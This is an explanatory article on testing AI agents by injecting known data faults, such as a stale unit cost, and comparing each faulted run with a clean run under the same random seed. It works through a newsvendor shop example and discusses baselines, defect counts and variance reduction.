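# Injecting known faults into data streams to test AI decision-makers: the clean-counterfactual design

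## What the design is, shown on one purchasing decision

Fault injection with a clean counterfactual is a method for testing AI agents, which are programs that take actions such as placing an order or changing a record. Most are now built on large language models. An evaluator runs the same agent on the same task twice, once with correct data and once with one piece of the data deliberately corrupted. The evaluator then subtracts one outcome from the other and treats the difference as the harm the corruption caused.

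When an agent gets a bad result on bad data, the result alone doesn't show whether the data caused it. Suppose an agent orders stock for a shop using an out-of-date price, and the shop loses money that day. The price may be to blame, but the agent may also have ordered badly even with the right price, or rain may have kept customers away. The day's accounts could look the same in each case. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works along with practitioners' records and found that many apparent failures of the model begin elsewhere in the system around it. An evaluator who suspects the data therefore needs to measure how much of the harm it caused.

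An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, from the first input to the outcome that the evaluator scores. A *fault* here is a known, deliberate change to the data the agent receives during an episode, such as an old price in place of the current one. The *clean run* is the agent's run on the uncorrupted data, and the *faulted run* is the same agent's run on the same task with the fault put in. The evaluator wants the clean run to show the *clean counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to this agent in this episode had the data been right.

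Chance complicates that comparison because a simulated shop uses random numbers to decide, for instance, how many customers turn up. Two runs with different customers will end differently whatever the agent read. Computers generate these numbers with a fixed formula that starts from a single number, the *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If the evaluator uses the same seed for both runs, both can have the same customers.

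The *paired loss* is then the cost of the faulted run minus the cost of its clean run under the same seed:

$$L = C_{\text{faulted}} - C_{\text{clean}}$$

The paired loss is positive when the fault did harm and negative when the faulted run happened to do better. When the outcome is a profit, cost is negative profit, so the paired loss is the clean run's profit minus the faulted run's.

### The shop

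In this invented example, a shop sells a perishable item for 10 apiece, and anything left at closing time is worthless. Daily demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100, and an agent must choose how many items to buy before it learns the demand. Each item now costs the shop 6, but the agent's data feed still lists the old cost of 4.

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after the vendor who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many will sell. For a price $p$, a unit cost $c$, an order $q$ and a demand $d$, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, write the profit as

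$$\pi(q,d) = p\cdot\min(q,d) - c\cdot q$$

The shop earns the price on whichever is smaller, the stock it bought or the demand, and it pays for everything it bought. The order that earns the most on average is the quantity $q^*$ that demand stays at or below with a particular probability:

$$P(d \le q^*) = \frac{p-c}{p}$$

The reason is that an extra item costs $c$ for certain but brings in $p$ only if it sells. Buying another item raises expected profit as long as $p$ times its chance of selling exceeds $c$. So the shop should stop when that chance drops to $c/p$, at which point the chance of demand falling short is $(p-c)/p$.

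At the true cost of 6, the ratio is (10 − 6)/10, or 0.4. Demand is spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the right order is 40. The next item would have a 60% chance of selling and bring in 6 on average, exactly what it costs. An agent that reads a cost of 4 gets a ratio of 0.6 and orders 60. At that point, the next item has only a 40% chance of selling and brings in 4 on average. The shop would break even on that item if it cost 4, but it pays 6 and so loses 2 on average.

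Now let the seed produce a demand of 30.

| | Clean run | Faulted run |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost the agent reads | 6 | 4 |
| Order | 40 | 60 |
| Items sold | 30 | 30 |
| Revenue | 300 | 300 |
| Supplier's bill, at 6 each | 240 | 360 |
| Profit | 60 | −60 |

The paired loss is 60 − (−60) = 120, the price of the 20 extra items the agent bought in the faulted run, none of which sold.

The supplier charges 6 in both runs because the fault changes only what the agent reads, not the actual cost. An evaluator who mistakenly used the stale cost of 4 to calculate profit in the faulted run would get 60, the same as in the clean run, and would wrongly conclude that the stale cost had done no harm.

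The subtraction also removes the effect of bad luck. Demand came in low, so even the clean run bought ten items too many, at a cost of 60. That loss occurs in both runs and cancels. Without the clean run, an evaluator who saw the 30 unsold items in the faulted run might have attributed the whole waste of 180 to the stale cost, when 60 of it would have happened anyway.

The example assumes an agent that follows the newsvendor rule, but real agents may not. *AIM-Bench* (2025) had language-model agents make purchase decisions over 20 rounds of the newsvendor task. Liu and colleagues, whose paper supplied the formula above, tested three older models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B) with a price of 12 and demand spread evenly between 1 and 300. At a cost of 3, the best order was 225, and GPT-4 ordered 182 on average. When the cost tripled to 9, the best order fell to 75, but GPT-4 still ordered 175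 on average.

An agent like that would probably show a paired loss close to zero if an evaluator fed it a stale cost, because it hardly uses the cost. The agent in the shop is a better buyer because it does use the cost, so a stale one makes its decision worse.

### The procedure

Written out in order, the evaluator's work looks like this.

1. Fix the task, the agent and the seed. Fixing the agent means holding its model version, instructions and tools constant as well. In the shop, the seed determines that demand will be 30.
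2. Run the agent on the correct data and record the outcome. This is the clean run: cost 6, order 40, profit 60.
3. Apply the fault at a named point. "The data were bad" is too vague to repeat. "The unit-cost field in the feed's reply read 4 where it should have read 6, from before the agent's first look at it" is specific enough for somebody else to reproduce.
4. Run the agent again from the start, with the same seed, and record the outcome in the same units. Nothing else should differ from the clean run except what follows from the fault.
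5. Subtract. The result is one paired loss, for one episode.
6. Repeat over many episodes with new seeds, and usually with many tasks and several kinds of fault, then look at the losses together.

The last step is necessary because the fault's cost depends on demand, so the result at a single level of demand can't establish it. The stale cost figure led to a loss of 120 when demand was 30, but if demand had been 50, the clean run would have earned 160 and the faulted run 140, a difference of only 20.

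*SARC-DQ* (Besanson, 2026), a single-author working paper on agents that act on defective business data, follows this pattern closely and also uses a newsvendor purchase. Besanson defines the loss as the realised cost of the agent's order when it sees the corrupted view, minus the realised cost of its order when it sees the true price, using the same draw of demand for both. Besanson concedes that single-episode losses are noisy, so the paper pools them. Its benchmark, GIGO-Bench, is probably the fullest published version of the design for language-model agents. In the main experiments, Besanson also put the newsvendor policy into the agent's instructions so that poor ordering would not hide the effect of the data.

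### Where the design comes from

Engineers who test the dependability of software have long used a similar method. They insert faults on purpose and compare the result with a fault-free execution, which they call a golden run or reference run. For example, *ZOFI* (2019), a tool for studying transient faults, runs a program once and records the output and running time. It then runs the program again on the same inputs, disturbs its state at a random moment and lets it continue. The second run may produce a different output, fail to finish until an alarm stops it, or produce the same output, which means that the fault did no visible damage.

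A difference between the two runs can be attributed to the fault because everything else is kept the same. In *Enhancing Failure Propagation Analysis in Cloud Computing Systems*, Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues (2019) kept the software, hardware and workload the same in both executions of a cloud platform and injected one fault per test, so that they could attribute any deviation to that fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) applies the same argument to AI agents. Its faulty and fault-free runs share the same input and the same model endpoint (the service that answers the agent's calls to the model), so the paper attributes differences between the recorded traces to the injected fault. It uses those traces to diagnose that something broke and where, whereas the paired loss is a number calculated at the end.

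The shared seed comes from operations research, where analysts often compare two versions of a simulated system, such as two staffing plans for a call centre, by sending the same simulated calls to both. They call this the method of common random numbers. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Monte Carlo simulation in the 1950s. (The "agents" in the title are simulated people in disease models, not AI systems.) *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) says the purpose is to attribute an observed difference to the systems being compared rather than to random fluctuation in the conditions. The design described above uses nearly the same method, but with one agent reading two versions of a price instead of two staffing plans.

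### How it differs from a robustness score

Most tests of agents on bad data instead compare how often an agent succeeds on ordinary tasks with how often it succeeds when something has interfered with the inputs, and report the drop. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 24 models. It introduced unclear user instructions and faulty tool outputs into existing benchmarks, ran four independent trials of each task, averaged the success rates and computed the relative change from noise-free to noisy conditions. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. On one of the benchmarks, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.30 under tool noise.

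*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) makes tool calls fail at set rates and likewise reports the share of tasks that agents complete at each rate. Its fault types include stale data, but the runs that isolated a single type covered timeouts, rate limits and partial responses, so they give no separate figure for stale data.

These scores work for many tasks where nobody could put a price on the outcome, but they give up two things that the paired design keeps. Suppose an evaluator compares a clean episode in which the shop's demand was 30 with a faulted episode in which demand was 50. The first earns 60 and the second earns 140, so the stale cost seems to have made the shop 80 richer. Yet matched comparisons show that the fault loses money at either level of demand. Averaging over enough episodes removes the effect of differing demand, but this is slow, and it still can't show how much the fault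 lost in any particular episode.

Counting successes also leaves out the size of a loss. If success means ending the day with a profit, both runs succeed at a demand of 50, and the score does not reflect the 20 that the shop lost because of the stale cost.

The paired design therefore gives a finer measurement, at least where the outcome has a price and the evaluator can run the episode twice. It is less clear what is being measured, since the 120 in the shop is a difference between two runs of one agent on one draw of demand. It is also unclear what can be concluded about the agent, which ordered sensibly for a cost of 4 and may have had no way to know that the figure was old. The evaluator also chose the fault and planted it in a simulation, so the loss may not carry over to live systems, where faults arrive unannounced and an agent can rarely repeat the same day.

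## The loss, and what it is measured against

For a single episode $i$ that costs $C_i(1)$ with the fault and $C_i(0)$ without it, the paired loss is

$$L_i = C_i(1) - C_i(0)$$

Researchers in causal inference call the two costs *potential outcomes*, because each is what would happen under one condition, and the difference between them an individual treatment effect. In ordinary life nobody can observe that difference. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) discusses tests in which a company shows some users one version of a website and the rest a new version. Each user sees only one version, so the company can estimate the average effect of the change but can't count the users it drove away. An evaluator who can rerun an episode sees both outcomes and so gets $L_i$ itself, provided that the clean run shows what would have happened without the fault. Using the same seed for both runs helps, though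 a language model may still answer the same input differently each time.

In the shop, the paired loss varied with demand. To find what the fault costs on average, it helps to treat demand as continuous between 0 and 100, which changes the profits below by little more than 1. An order of $q$ then sells $q - q^2/200$ items on average, and at the true cost of 6 the expected profit is

$$10\left(q - \frac{q^2}{200}\right) - 6q = 80 - \frac{(q-40)^2}{20}$$

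The best order, 40, earns 80. Any other order earns less, and the gap grows with the square of the distance from 40. The agent that reads a cost of 4 and orders 60 earns 60 on average, so its expected paired loss is 20.

### Three baselines

That loss of 20 is measured against the same agent's run on clean data. An evaluator could also compare the faulted run with the best possible decision on clean data, or with a fixed reference policy independent of the agent. The choice makes little difference for an agent that buys perfectly when the data are right, but real agents often make mistakes even then.

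An agent that orders 50 every day, regardless of the cost, earns 75 on average, 5 less than the best order would earn. A stale cost doesn't reduce its earnings, because it would have ordered 50 anyway.

Language models have come close to this behaviour. *AIM-Bench* describes a buyer's order with the formula

$$q = \mu + (1-\alpha)(q^* - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is average demand and $q^*$ is the best order. The anchoring factor $\alpha$ is 0 for a buyer who places the best order and 1 for a buyer who always orders average demand. GPT-4o scored between 0.925 and 1 in the benchmark's newsvendor task and GPT-4.1 scored 0.405, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, too, the models' orders clustered around average demand. All of these are models from 2025 or earlier.

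A buyer with GPT-4.1's factor would move about 60% of the way from 50 to the best order. In the shop, this buyer would order 44 items at the true cost and 56 at the stale one. In the table, this buyer falls between the other two.

| Agent | Order, clean | Order, faulted | Expected profit, clean | Expected profit, faulted | Regret of the clean run | Loss due to the fault | Shortfall from the optimum |
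|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the newsvendor rule | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Goes 60% of the way | 44 | 56 | 79.2 | 67.2 | 0.8 | 12 | 12.8 |
| Always orders 50 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 75 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

*Regret* is how much worse a decision does than the best decision available on the true data. The last three columns are related in a simple way. Write $J(q)$ for the expected profit of an order at the true cost. Then

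$$\underbrace{J(q^*) - J(q_{\text{faulted}})}_{\text{shortfall}} = \underbrace{J(q^*) - J(q_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{regret of the clean run}} + \underbrace{J(q_{\text{clean}}) - J(q_{\text{faulted}})}_{\text{loss due to the fault}}$$

The identity adds and subtracts the clean run's profit to separate the loss caused by the fault from the loss caused by poor buying. An evaluator who looked only at the shortfall would blame the stale cost for the 5 lost by the agent that always orders 50, when poor buying caused all of it. But the same agent would rank as the most robust of the three if the evaluator looked only at the fault loss.

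For an agent with no regret, the fault loss is the whole shortfall. Researchers who study prediction reached the same quantity from another direction. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017) considers a system that predicts a set of costs $\hat{c}$ and then picks the plan $w^*(\hat{c})$ that looks cheapest under the prediction. Its loss is the excess cost of that plan at the true costs $c$:

$$\ell(\hat{c}, c) = c^{\top} w^*(\hat{c}) - z^*(c)$$

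Here $z^*(c)$ is the lowest cost any plan could have achieved. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) calls the excess over this cost "decision regret". If a stale price replaces the wrong prediction, the formula gives the extra amount a competent buyer pays because the price is stale.

### Why a bad buyer looks safe

Besanson found the pattern in the table's top and bottom rows in a small pilot of the SARC-DQ experiments. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 decided how much stock to order at a price that was sometimes stale. One run used a naive prompt with no purchasing policy, and another included the newsvendor policy in the instructions. Besanson measured how faithfully the orders followed the price, which the paper calls decision elasticity. He also measured the *action-defect rate* (ADR), the share of faulted episodes in which the paired loss was large enough to matter.

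| Prompt | Episodes scored | Elasticity | Agent's ADR | Oracle's ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 89 of 100 | 0.000 | 0% | 44% |
| With the policy | 100 of 100 | 0.992 | 42% | 43% |

The oracle here is a program that computes the best order for whatever price it receives, stale or not. With the policy in its instructions, the agent behaved almost exactly like the oracle and suffered defects at almost the same rate. With the naive prompt, it suffered no defects, but its regret against the oracle on clean data was $2,520. Bad prices did not harm the agent because it barely used prices at all, which Besanson calls the "incompetence shield".

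The same model produced both results, so the protection came from how the evaluator had set up the agent, including its instructions. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one model on one task, and the whole pilot cost $5.13. A third run had to be discarded because most of the agent's replies ended before reaching a decision, leaving five usable pairs out of 100. The scoring software still rated the result "supported" from those five, so Besanson added a rule that any run with fewer than 80 scored episodes in 100 is invalid. But the explanation doesn't depend much on the pilot, since it also holds for the buyer who always orders 50.

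A fault loss near zero can mean either that the agent resisted the fault or that it ignored the data. Readers need the clean run's regret as well as the loss to tell which happened.

### What goes wrong with the optimum as a baseline

At one point, Besanson measured losses against the theoretical optimum. Under that definition, an oracle acting on clean data scored as heavily defective, so Besanson switched to comparing against the order the same agent would place if it saw the true price. Besanson explains that the old metric had measured the agent's decision noise instead of the corruption.

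That explanation seems incomplete. An oracle has no decision noise, so it would have lost nothing on clean data if the baseline had been the best order available before demand was known. The old baseline probably let the luck of demand affect the score, as it would if it used the best order *in hindsight*. When demand in the shop turns out to be 30, the best order in hindsight is 30, which earns 120. An agent that sensibly ordered 40 earns 60 and appears to have lost half its profit, although no buyer could have known what demand would be. Averaged over all levels of demand, perfect foresight would earn 200 and the best real policy earns 80, so the gap is 120 even when no faults are injected.

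Hindsight baselines are useful for ranking agents. In its multi-period task, *AIM-Bench* works out the best quantity for every order after the fact and scores agents by their distance from it. GPT-4.1 and Qwen-2.5-72B ran out of stock in 25.0% and 25.6% of periods, but their distances were 467 and 608, so the measure distinguished two agents with nearly the same stockout rate. To measure the effect of one stale price, the agent's own clean run is the better baseline, because mistakes the agent makes in both runs cancel out.

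### A fixed reference

Using the agent's own clean run as the baseline also has a drawback, because every agent gets a different baseline. Suppose the shopkeeper could order 50 every day without an agent. Compared with that policy, the competent agent earns 5 more when the cost is right and 15 less when it is stale. The agent is therefore worth having as long as the cost is stale on fewer than a quarter of days. At exactly a quarter, its average profit falls to 75, the same as the fixed order's. Neither the fault loss of 20 nor the regret of 0 gives this threshold directly.

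Philosophers and computer scientists who define harm must also choose what to measure it against. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare an action with a chosen default. The default might be a placebo for a medicine, or standard clinical practice for a negligent medical decision. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead judges outcomes against a fixed level of well-being, called the default utility, which is built into the model. Both approaches require someone to choose the default before calculating the harm.

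Research on image recognition shows that the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) added fog, blur, noise and other corruptions to photographs and tested how well networks still recognised them. They divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, so AlexNet scored 100 and lower was better. The newer ResNet-50 scored 76.7, but it also had a lower error rate on clean photographs, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's own clean errors before dividing, robustness seemed to have declined slightly from AlexNet to the ResNets. The newer networks did better on corrupted photographs mainly because they were more accurate in general.

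A shop choosing between two agents would care about total errors or total profit, and a fixed reference works well for that. Measuring the fault's effect requires the difference between the same agent's results on the clean and faulted streams.

### When the fault pays

Some paired losses are negative. If demand is 70, the shop sells its 40 items and earns 160 in the clean run. In the faulted run it sells 60 and earns 240, so the stale cost raises its earnings by 80 and the paired loss is −80.

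The loss depends on demand as follows. When demand is 40 or less, none of the 20 extra items sells and the fault loses 120. From there, each further customer reduces the loss by 10, until demand reaches 60 and every extra item sells, for a gain of 80. Demand falls in the lowest range 40% of the time, in the middle 20% of the time (with an average loss of 20) and in the highest range 40% of the time:

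$$0.4 \times 120 + 0.2 \times 20 - 0.4 \times 80 = 20$$

*Clipping* the losses, or counting every negative one as zero, inflates the mean because it erases the gains on lucky days but keeps the losses on unlucky days at full value. An evaluator might clip because it can seem odd to credit a wrong price with a gain. In the shop, clipping raises the mean from 20 to about 55.

Clipping can also produce a positive mean loss when the fault does no harm on average. An overcautious agent might always order ten fewer than the rule says. It would buy 30 at the true cost and 50 at the stale one, and both orders would earn 75 on average because one is ten below the ideal 40 and the other is ten above it. The agent's expected fault loss is therefore zero, but its clipped mean would be about 43. An agent that ordered twenty fewer than the rule would profit from the stale cost, which would raise its order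 from 20 to the ideal 40. Its regret would be 20 and its fault loss −20, so its total shortfall would be zero.

Besanson keeps negative losses instead of clipping them to zero, noting that the preregistered plan did not include clipping, and treats small negative averages as noise. In one experiment, a checking program replaced stale prices with good ones before the agent acted. The remaining mean loss was −0.5, with a 95% interval from −3.7 to 1.9, which Besanson considers consistent with zero. Clipping the losses from the same episodes would have made the mean positive, and the repair would have looked incomplete.

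The clipped average is the expected harm, as Richens and colleagues define it. They define harm as the amount by which the default would have been better, or zero if it would have been worse, and benefit the other way round. They prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility. In the shop, expected harm is about 55 and expected benefit about 35, which gives the net loss of 20.

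Whether to report the harm separately depends on who bears it. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of the people who have it. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but the second kills some who would have lived without it, amounting to 10% of all patients. Those deaths matter even though other patients gain. A shopkeeper who loses 120 on Monday and gains 80 on Tuesday can reasonably net the two, because the same person bears both. If each episode concerned a different customer's loan or prescription, an evaluator would have good reason to report harm and benefit separately.

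### Counting defects

The ADR turns each paired loss into a yes or no. An episode counts as a defect if its loss reaches the *materiality threshold*, a set share $\tau$ of what the clean run cost:

$$\text{ADR} = \text{share of faulted episodes with } L_i \ge \tau\, C_i(0)$$

Besanson fixed $\tau$ at 0.005, or half a percent, before the experiments. For this threshold, we can measure the shop's cost by the supplier's bill rather than by negative profit, because a day that earned 60 would have a cost of −60, and a share of that makes no sense as a threshold. The bill in the clean run is 240, so any loss of 1.2 or more is a defect.

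The stale cost leads the agent to place the same wrong order in every episode, but that order does harm only when demand is below 52, so the ADR is about 52%. This is the share of episodes in which the wrong order reduces profit, not the share of decisions that the fault makes wrong. The expected loss is 20, a quarter of the clean profit.

The ADR can also rank faults badly. If the faulty feed had listed 8 rather than 4, the agent would order 20, and its expected loss would again be 20. But it would earn less than the clean run on every day when demand exceeded about 32, so the ADR would be about 68%. The two errors cost the shop the same on average, but an evaluator who counted defects would call the overpriced feed worse.

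As the error in the price shrinks, the expected loss falls towards zero much faster than the ADR does. If the feed gave a price of 5.9 instead of 6, the agent would order 41 items instead of 40. The expected loss would be about 0.05, too little for a shop to notice. But on roughly 40% of days the extra item would go unsold, at a cost of 6, well above the threshold of 1.2.

A higher threshold would remove that trivial fault. At 3% of the bill, an unsold item costing 6 no longer counts, and the ADR for the 5.9 feed drops from about 40% to nothing, while the ADR for the 4 feed stays above 50%. The ADR therefore depends heavily on the threshold. Besanson recalculated the oracle's mean ADR over a range of thresholds, and it fell from 0.6225 at the lowest to 0.3325 at the highest. The registered threshold of half a percent gave 0.6175, so it excluded almost nothing that the lowest one included.

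Besanson argues that the verdicts don't depend on the choice, since the curve is smooth, with no sudden change near the registered value. That is fair for the main claim, because the preregistered bar was an ADR of at least 20% and the oracle clears it throughout. The oracle is also a reasonable stand-in for the agents, because its predictions differed from their measured rates by only 0.015 on average, although Besanson didn't rescore the agents themselves. But a stricter threshold could have reduced Besanson's headline figure from 60% to nearer a third. That figure is how often a fault became a material defect in episodes where the sign of trouble lay in information about the value, such as its date.

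The financial loss is less certain than the count. In a separate experiment, the mean loss from stale-price faults was 134, with a 95% interval from −31.9 to 305.2. The interval includes zero, so by the paper's own rule the effect is not established. Only one kind of fault, a silent change of unit, had a mean loss clearly above zero, and it made up 83% of the total loss in that experiment. The ADR gives each defect the same weight, so it can't show that one kind of fault accounts for most of the loss.

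Medical statisticians have long argued over this kind of count. Drug trials often report the share of patients who improve by more than a set amount, and Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, show that comparing these shares takes more patients than comparing averages. To detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, a trial that compares averages needs 526 patients in each. A trial that compares the shares above a cutoff needs at least 827, and 4,053 if the cutoff is far out in the tail. Snapinn and Jiang also object that most cutoffs are arbitrary, since a weight loss of 4.9% hardly differs from one of 5.1%. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* adds, about Alzheimer's disease, that one threshold is unlikely to suit every patient in every context.

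One of their criticisms doesn't apply to the ADR. A patient who "responds" in a trial might have recovered anyway, and nobody knows how the same patient would have done on the placebo. The ADR applies its threshold to the paired difference, so a loss that would have happened even with the right price doesn't count against the fault. The ADR is also steadier than the mean when one very large loss dominates the sample. And a count makes sense where something happens at the cutoff, for example if any loss above a certain size requires a manager to investigate. Snapinn and Jiang allow for such cases, and otherwise recommend looking at the average difference together with several cutoffs. That advice suits the ADR well. GIGO-Bench's specification lists the median and the 90th and 99th percentiles of the loss alongside the mean, which would show a reader most of what the ADR leaves out.

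### When the outcome is only pass or fail

Many tasks have no natural measure of loss. *AgentCheck* (2026) feeds agents faulty replies from their tools and scores whether they cope. The best of its five agents passed 105 of 120 tests and the worst passed 77, and all five did worst on stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. In one test, three of the agents gave a figure from the 2011 census as India's current population. The benchmark can record this as a failure, but it scores it the same whether the figure is used for a quiz or for a vaccine order.

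In the shop example, a pass/fail score misses much of the harm. If any profit counts as a pass, the clean run passes when demand exceeds 24 and the faulted run when it exceeds 36, so the pass rate falls from 76% to 64%. The score reflects harm only on the 12% of days when demand is between those levels. On the worst days, when demand is below 24, the fault still loses the shop 120, but both runs fail and the score doesn't change. It also doesn't change on tasks the agent can't do even without the fault, which is one reason *SSCBench* (2026) injects a fault only after the agent has solved the clean version.

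A different pass mark could reverse the finding. If passing required earning at least 200 in a day, the clean run would never pass, because 40 items can't earn more than 160. The faulted run would pass on 44% of days, so an evaluator using that mark would report that stale prices improve the agent.

Pairing still helps when outcomes are pass or fail, because it shows which episodes changed and lets the evaluator count the broken ones directly. Without pairing, two success rates leave a wide range of possibilities. In AgentNoiseBench, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 56% to 30% under tool noise. On those two figures alone, the noise could have broken as few as 26% of the attempts, or as many as 56% if it also rescued some that would have failed. Kallus derives limits of this kind and proves that, outside special cases, even unlimited data from an ordinary experiment can't narrow them to a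 single number. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that the true value reaches either end of the range only under extreme conditions, but the range between them is still wide.

Some tests use a graded score, which captures more of the size of the harm. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) gives network-repair agents different versions of the same support ticket for the same broken network, and a language model grades each diagnosis. The tickets in a pair differ in one factor, so the paper attributes the difference in their grades to that factor. A grade can show that a diagnosis got somewhat worse, but it depends on the grader and can't be added up across tasks as money can.

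Setting the prices also takes judgement. The shop's accounts include unsold stock but not the customers it turns away. On average, the clean order of 40 leaves 18 customers a day without the item, and the faulted order of 60 leaves 8. If the shopkeeper put the lost goodwill at 2 per customer, both runs would be worth 44 and the expected loss of 20 would vanish, even though the agent, the fault and the orders were unchanged.

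## The same seed: what it holds fixed and what it does not

A day's profit in the shop depends much more on demand than on the stale cost. With the right cost, the shop loses 240 on a day with no customers and earns 160 on a day with 40 or more, while the stale cost lowers profit by only 20 on average. If both runs face the same customers, most of the variation due to demand cancels when their profits are compared.

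To see how much cancels, let $X$ be the clean run's profit and $Y$ the faulted run's, so that $X - Y$ is the paired loss. Write $x$ and $y$ for how far each profit lies from its own average on a given day. The loss then lies $x - y$ from its average, and

$$(x-y)^2 = x^2 + y^2 - 2xy$$

Averaging each term over all possible days gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) = \operatorname{Var}X + \operatorname{Var}Y - 2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)$$

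The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The covariance is the average of $xy$, which is positive when the two runs tend to do well on the same days. If the runs have independent demand, the covariance is zero and the two variances add up.

With demand spread evenly from 0 to 100, the number of items sold from an order of $q$ has a variance of $q^3/300 - q^4/40000$. Each sale brings in 10, so the variance of profit is 100 times as large, or 14,933 for the clean order of 40 and 39,600 for the faulted order of 60. When both runs face the same demand, the covariance of their profits is 22,933.

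| | Separate demand | Shared demand |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference | 54,533 | 8,667 |
| Episodes for a standard error of 10 | about 545 in each arm | about 87 pairs |
| Runs of the agent | about 1,090 | about 174 |

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated average and the true one, and it equals √(variance / number of episodes). A standard error of 10 is about the largest that would be useful here, because the true loss of 20 would then be only two standard errors from zero.

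In a task with a single decision, the evaluator can eliminate the noise from demand. The agent orders before it learns the demand, so its order can't depend on the demand. Once the evaluator has recorded one order of 40 and one of 60, it can calculate the profit from each at every level of demand without calling the model again. A single pair of runs is then enough to find the average loss of 20.

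In GIGO-Bench, Besanson uses a single draw per episode. Averaging each recorded pair of orders over many draws would have taken almost no extra computation and might have narrowed the wide interval around the stale-price loss, although losses also vary with the size of the price error. But averaging would change the meaning of the ADR. In the shop, the ADR would rise from about 52% to 100%, because the faulted order is worse on average in every episode.

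The shortcut fails once a task has several steps, because Monday's demand affects what the agent sees on Tuesday. The evaluator then has to run the agent again for each new seed, so the savings from pairing matter more.

### How much pairing saves

The most direct study of paired seeds is Sharma's *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which used a simulated economy where a government learns a tax policy for 100 households. Sharma compared governments that could also pay a universal basic income with governments that couldn't, training both versions on each of 22 seeds. He repeated this for three government objectives. The correlation between the two versions' results across seeds ranged from 0.681 to 0.993 and was usually above 0.9.

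For the government that aimed at both growth and equality, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 when the 44 runs were analysed as pairs, and −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, when they were treated as independent. Both analyses use the same runs, so the estimate is the same and the comparison shows how much precision an analyst loses by ignoring the pairing. It doesn't test paired seeds against a fresh set of unpaired ones. Pairing also made the interval for output per person about ten times narrower, but that interval still included zero.

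Sharma estimates that if two versions vary about equally and their correlation is $\rho$, then $r$ paired runs are worth about $r/(1-\rho)$ independent ones. In the shop example, this shortcut overstates the reduction in runs. The correlation of 0.94 suggests a 17-fold reduction, but the true figure from the table is about 6-fold. The faulted run's larger order makes its profit vary more than the clean run's, and the clean run can't cancel the extra variation. Many faults will probably have a similar effect, because they lead an agent to take bigger or smaller risks.

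Pairing can even make the average harder to estimate. Suppose a trading agent's data feed reverses the sign of a forecast, so the agent buys whenever it should have sold. Every market movement that earns money in the clean run then loses the same amount in the faulted run, and $Y = -X$. The variance of the difference is four times the variance of $X$, compared with twice for independent runs, so the evaluator would need twice as many episodes. Sharma's formula covers this case, and he points out that paired inference stays valid whatever the sign of the correlation. Each paired loss is still correct for its own episode, so an evaluator who wants individual losses should pair anyway.

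High correlations in one simulator don't guarantee them in another. Sharma suspects that his high correlations came from training, since a given seed tended to lead both governments towards the same kind of tax regime. When an evaluator tests a finished language model, the seed doesn't affect training, so what the two runs share depends on how the simulator uses its random numbers.

### Keeping the draws in step

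Two runs can start from the same seed and still have different customers. Suppose the shop's simulator has one random number generator, which produces 30 and then 72. Any order above 50 needs a second van, and the simulator draws that van's arrival time before it draws the demand.

In the clean run, the shop orders 40 items and needs no second van, so the draw of 30 becomes its demand and it earns 60. In the faulted run, it orders 60 and the draw of 30 is used for the van. Demand is then the next draw, 72, so the shop sells all 60 items and earns 240. The paired loss is −180, which implies that the stale cost made the shop richer, although at a demand of 30 it costs the shop 120. If the simulation continued for a month, every later draw would also be shifted by one place.

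Klein and colleagues describe this problem in models of disease, where most simulators draw everything from one central generator. They report that the covariance between two such simulations tends to be small in practice, even with a shared seed, because the runs fall out of step at the first difference. Their cure gives each random event a number that doesn't depend on what else has happened in the run:

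1. Every type of random decision has its own stream of numbers. The software converts the decision's name into an offset and applies it to the seed, so the stream for "does this person become infected?" starts from the same place in both runs.
2. At each time step, the software resets every stream and jumps it forward once for each step so far. The stream's position then depends only on the seed and the time step, however many numbers the run used earlier.
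3. Each stream supplies numbers at most once per time step, although it can supply thousands together.
4. Every simulated person has a slot, which is a fixed place in the list of numbers. If the people in slots 0, 5 and 21 need a number, the software draws 22 and hands out the 1st, 6th and 22nd. Nobody else's death or recovery changes what they receive.

Births need an extra rule because one run may have more of them than the other. The software picks a newborn's slot with a draw tied to a parent, so the same child gets the same slot in both runs. Occasionally, two children get the same slot and share their random numbers. For events that involve two people, such as one infecting the other, the software uses a fixed formula to combine their random numbers.

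A shop simulator could copy most of this. It would need one stream for demand and another for deliveries, a jump for each day, and a slot for each product if the shop sold several. The second van's number would then come from the delivery stream, so demand would be 30 in both runs.

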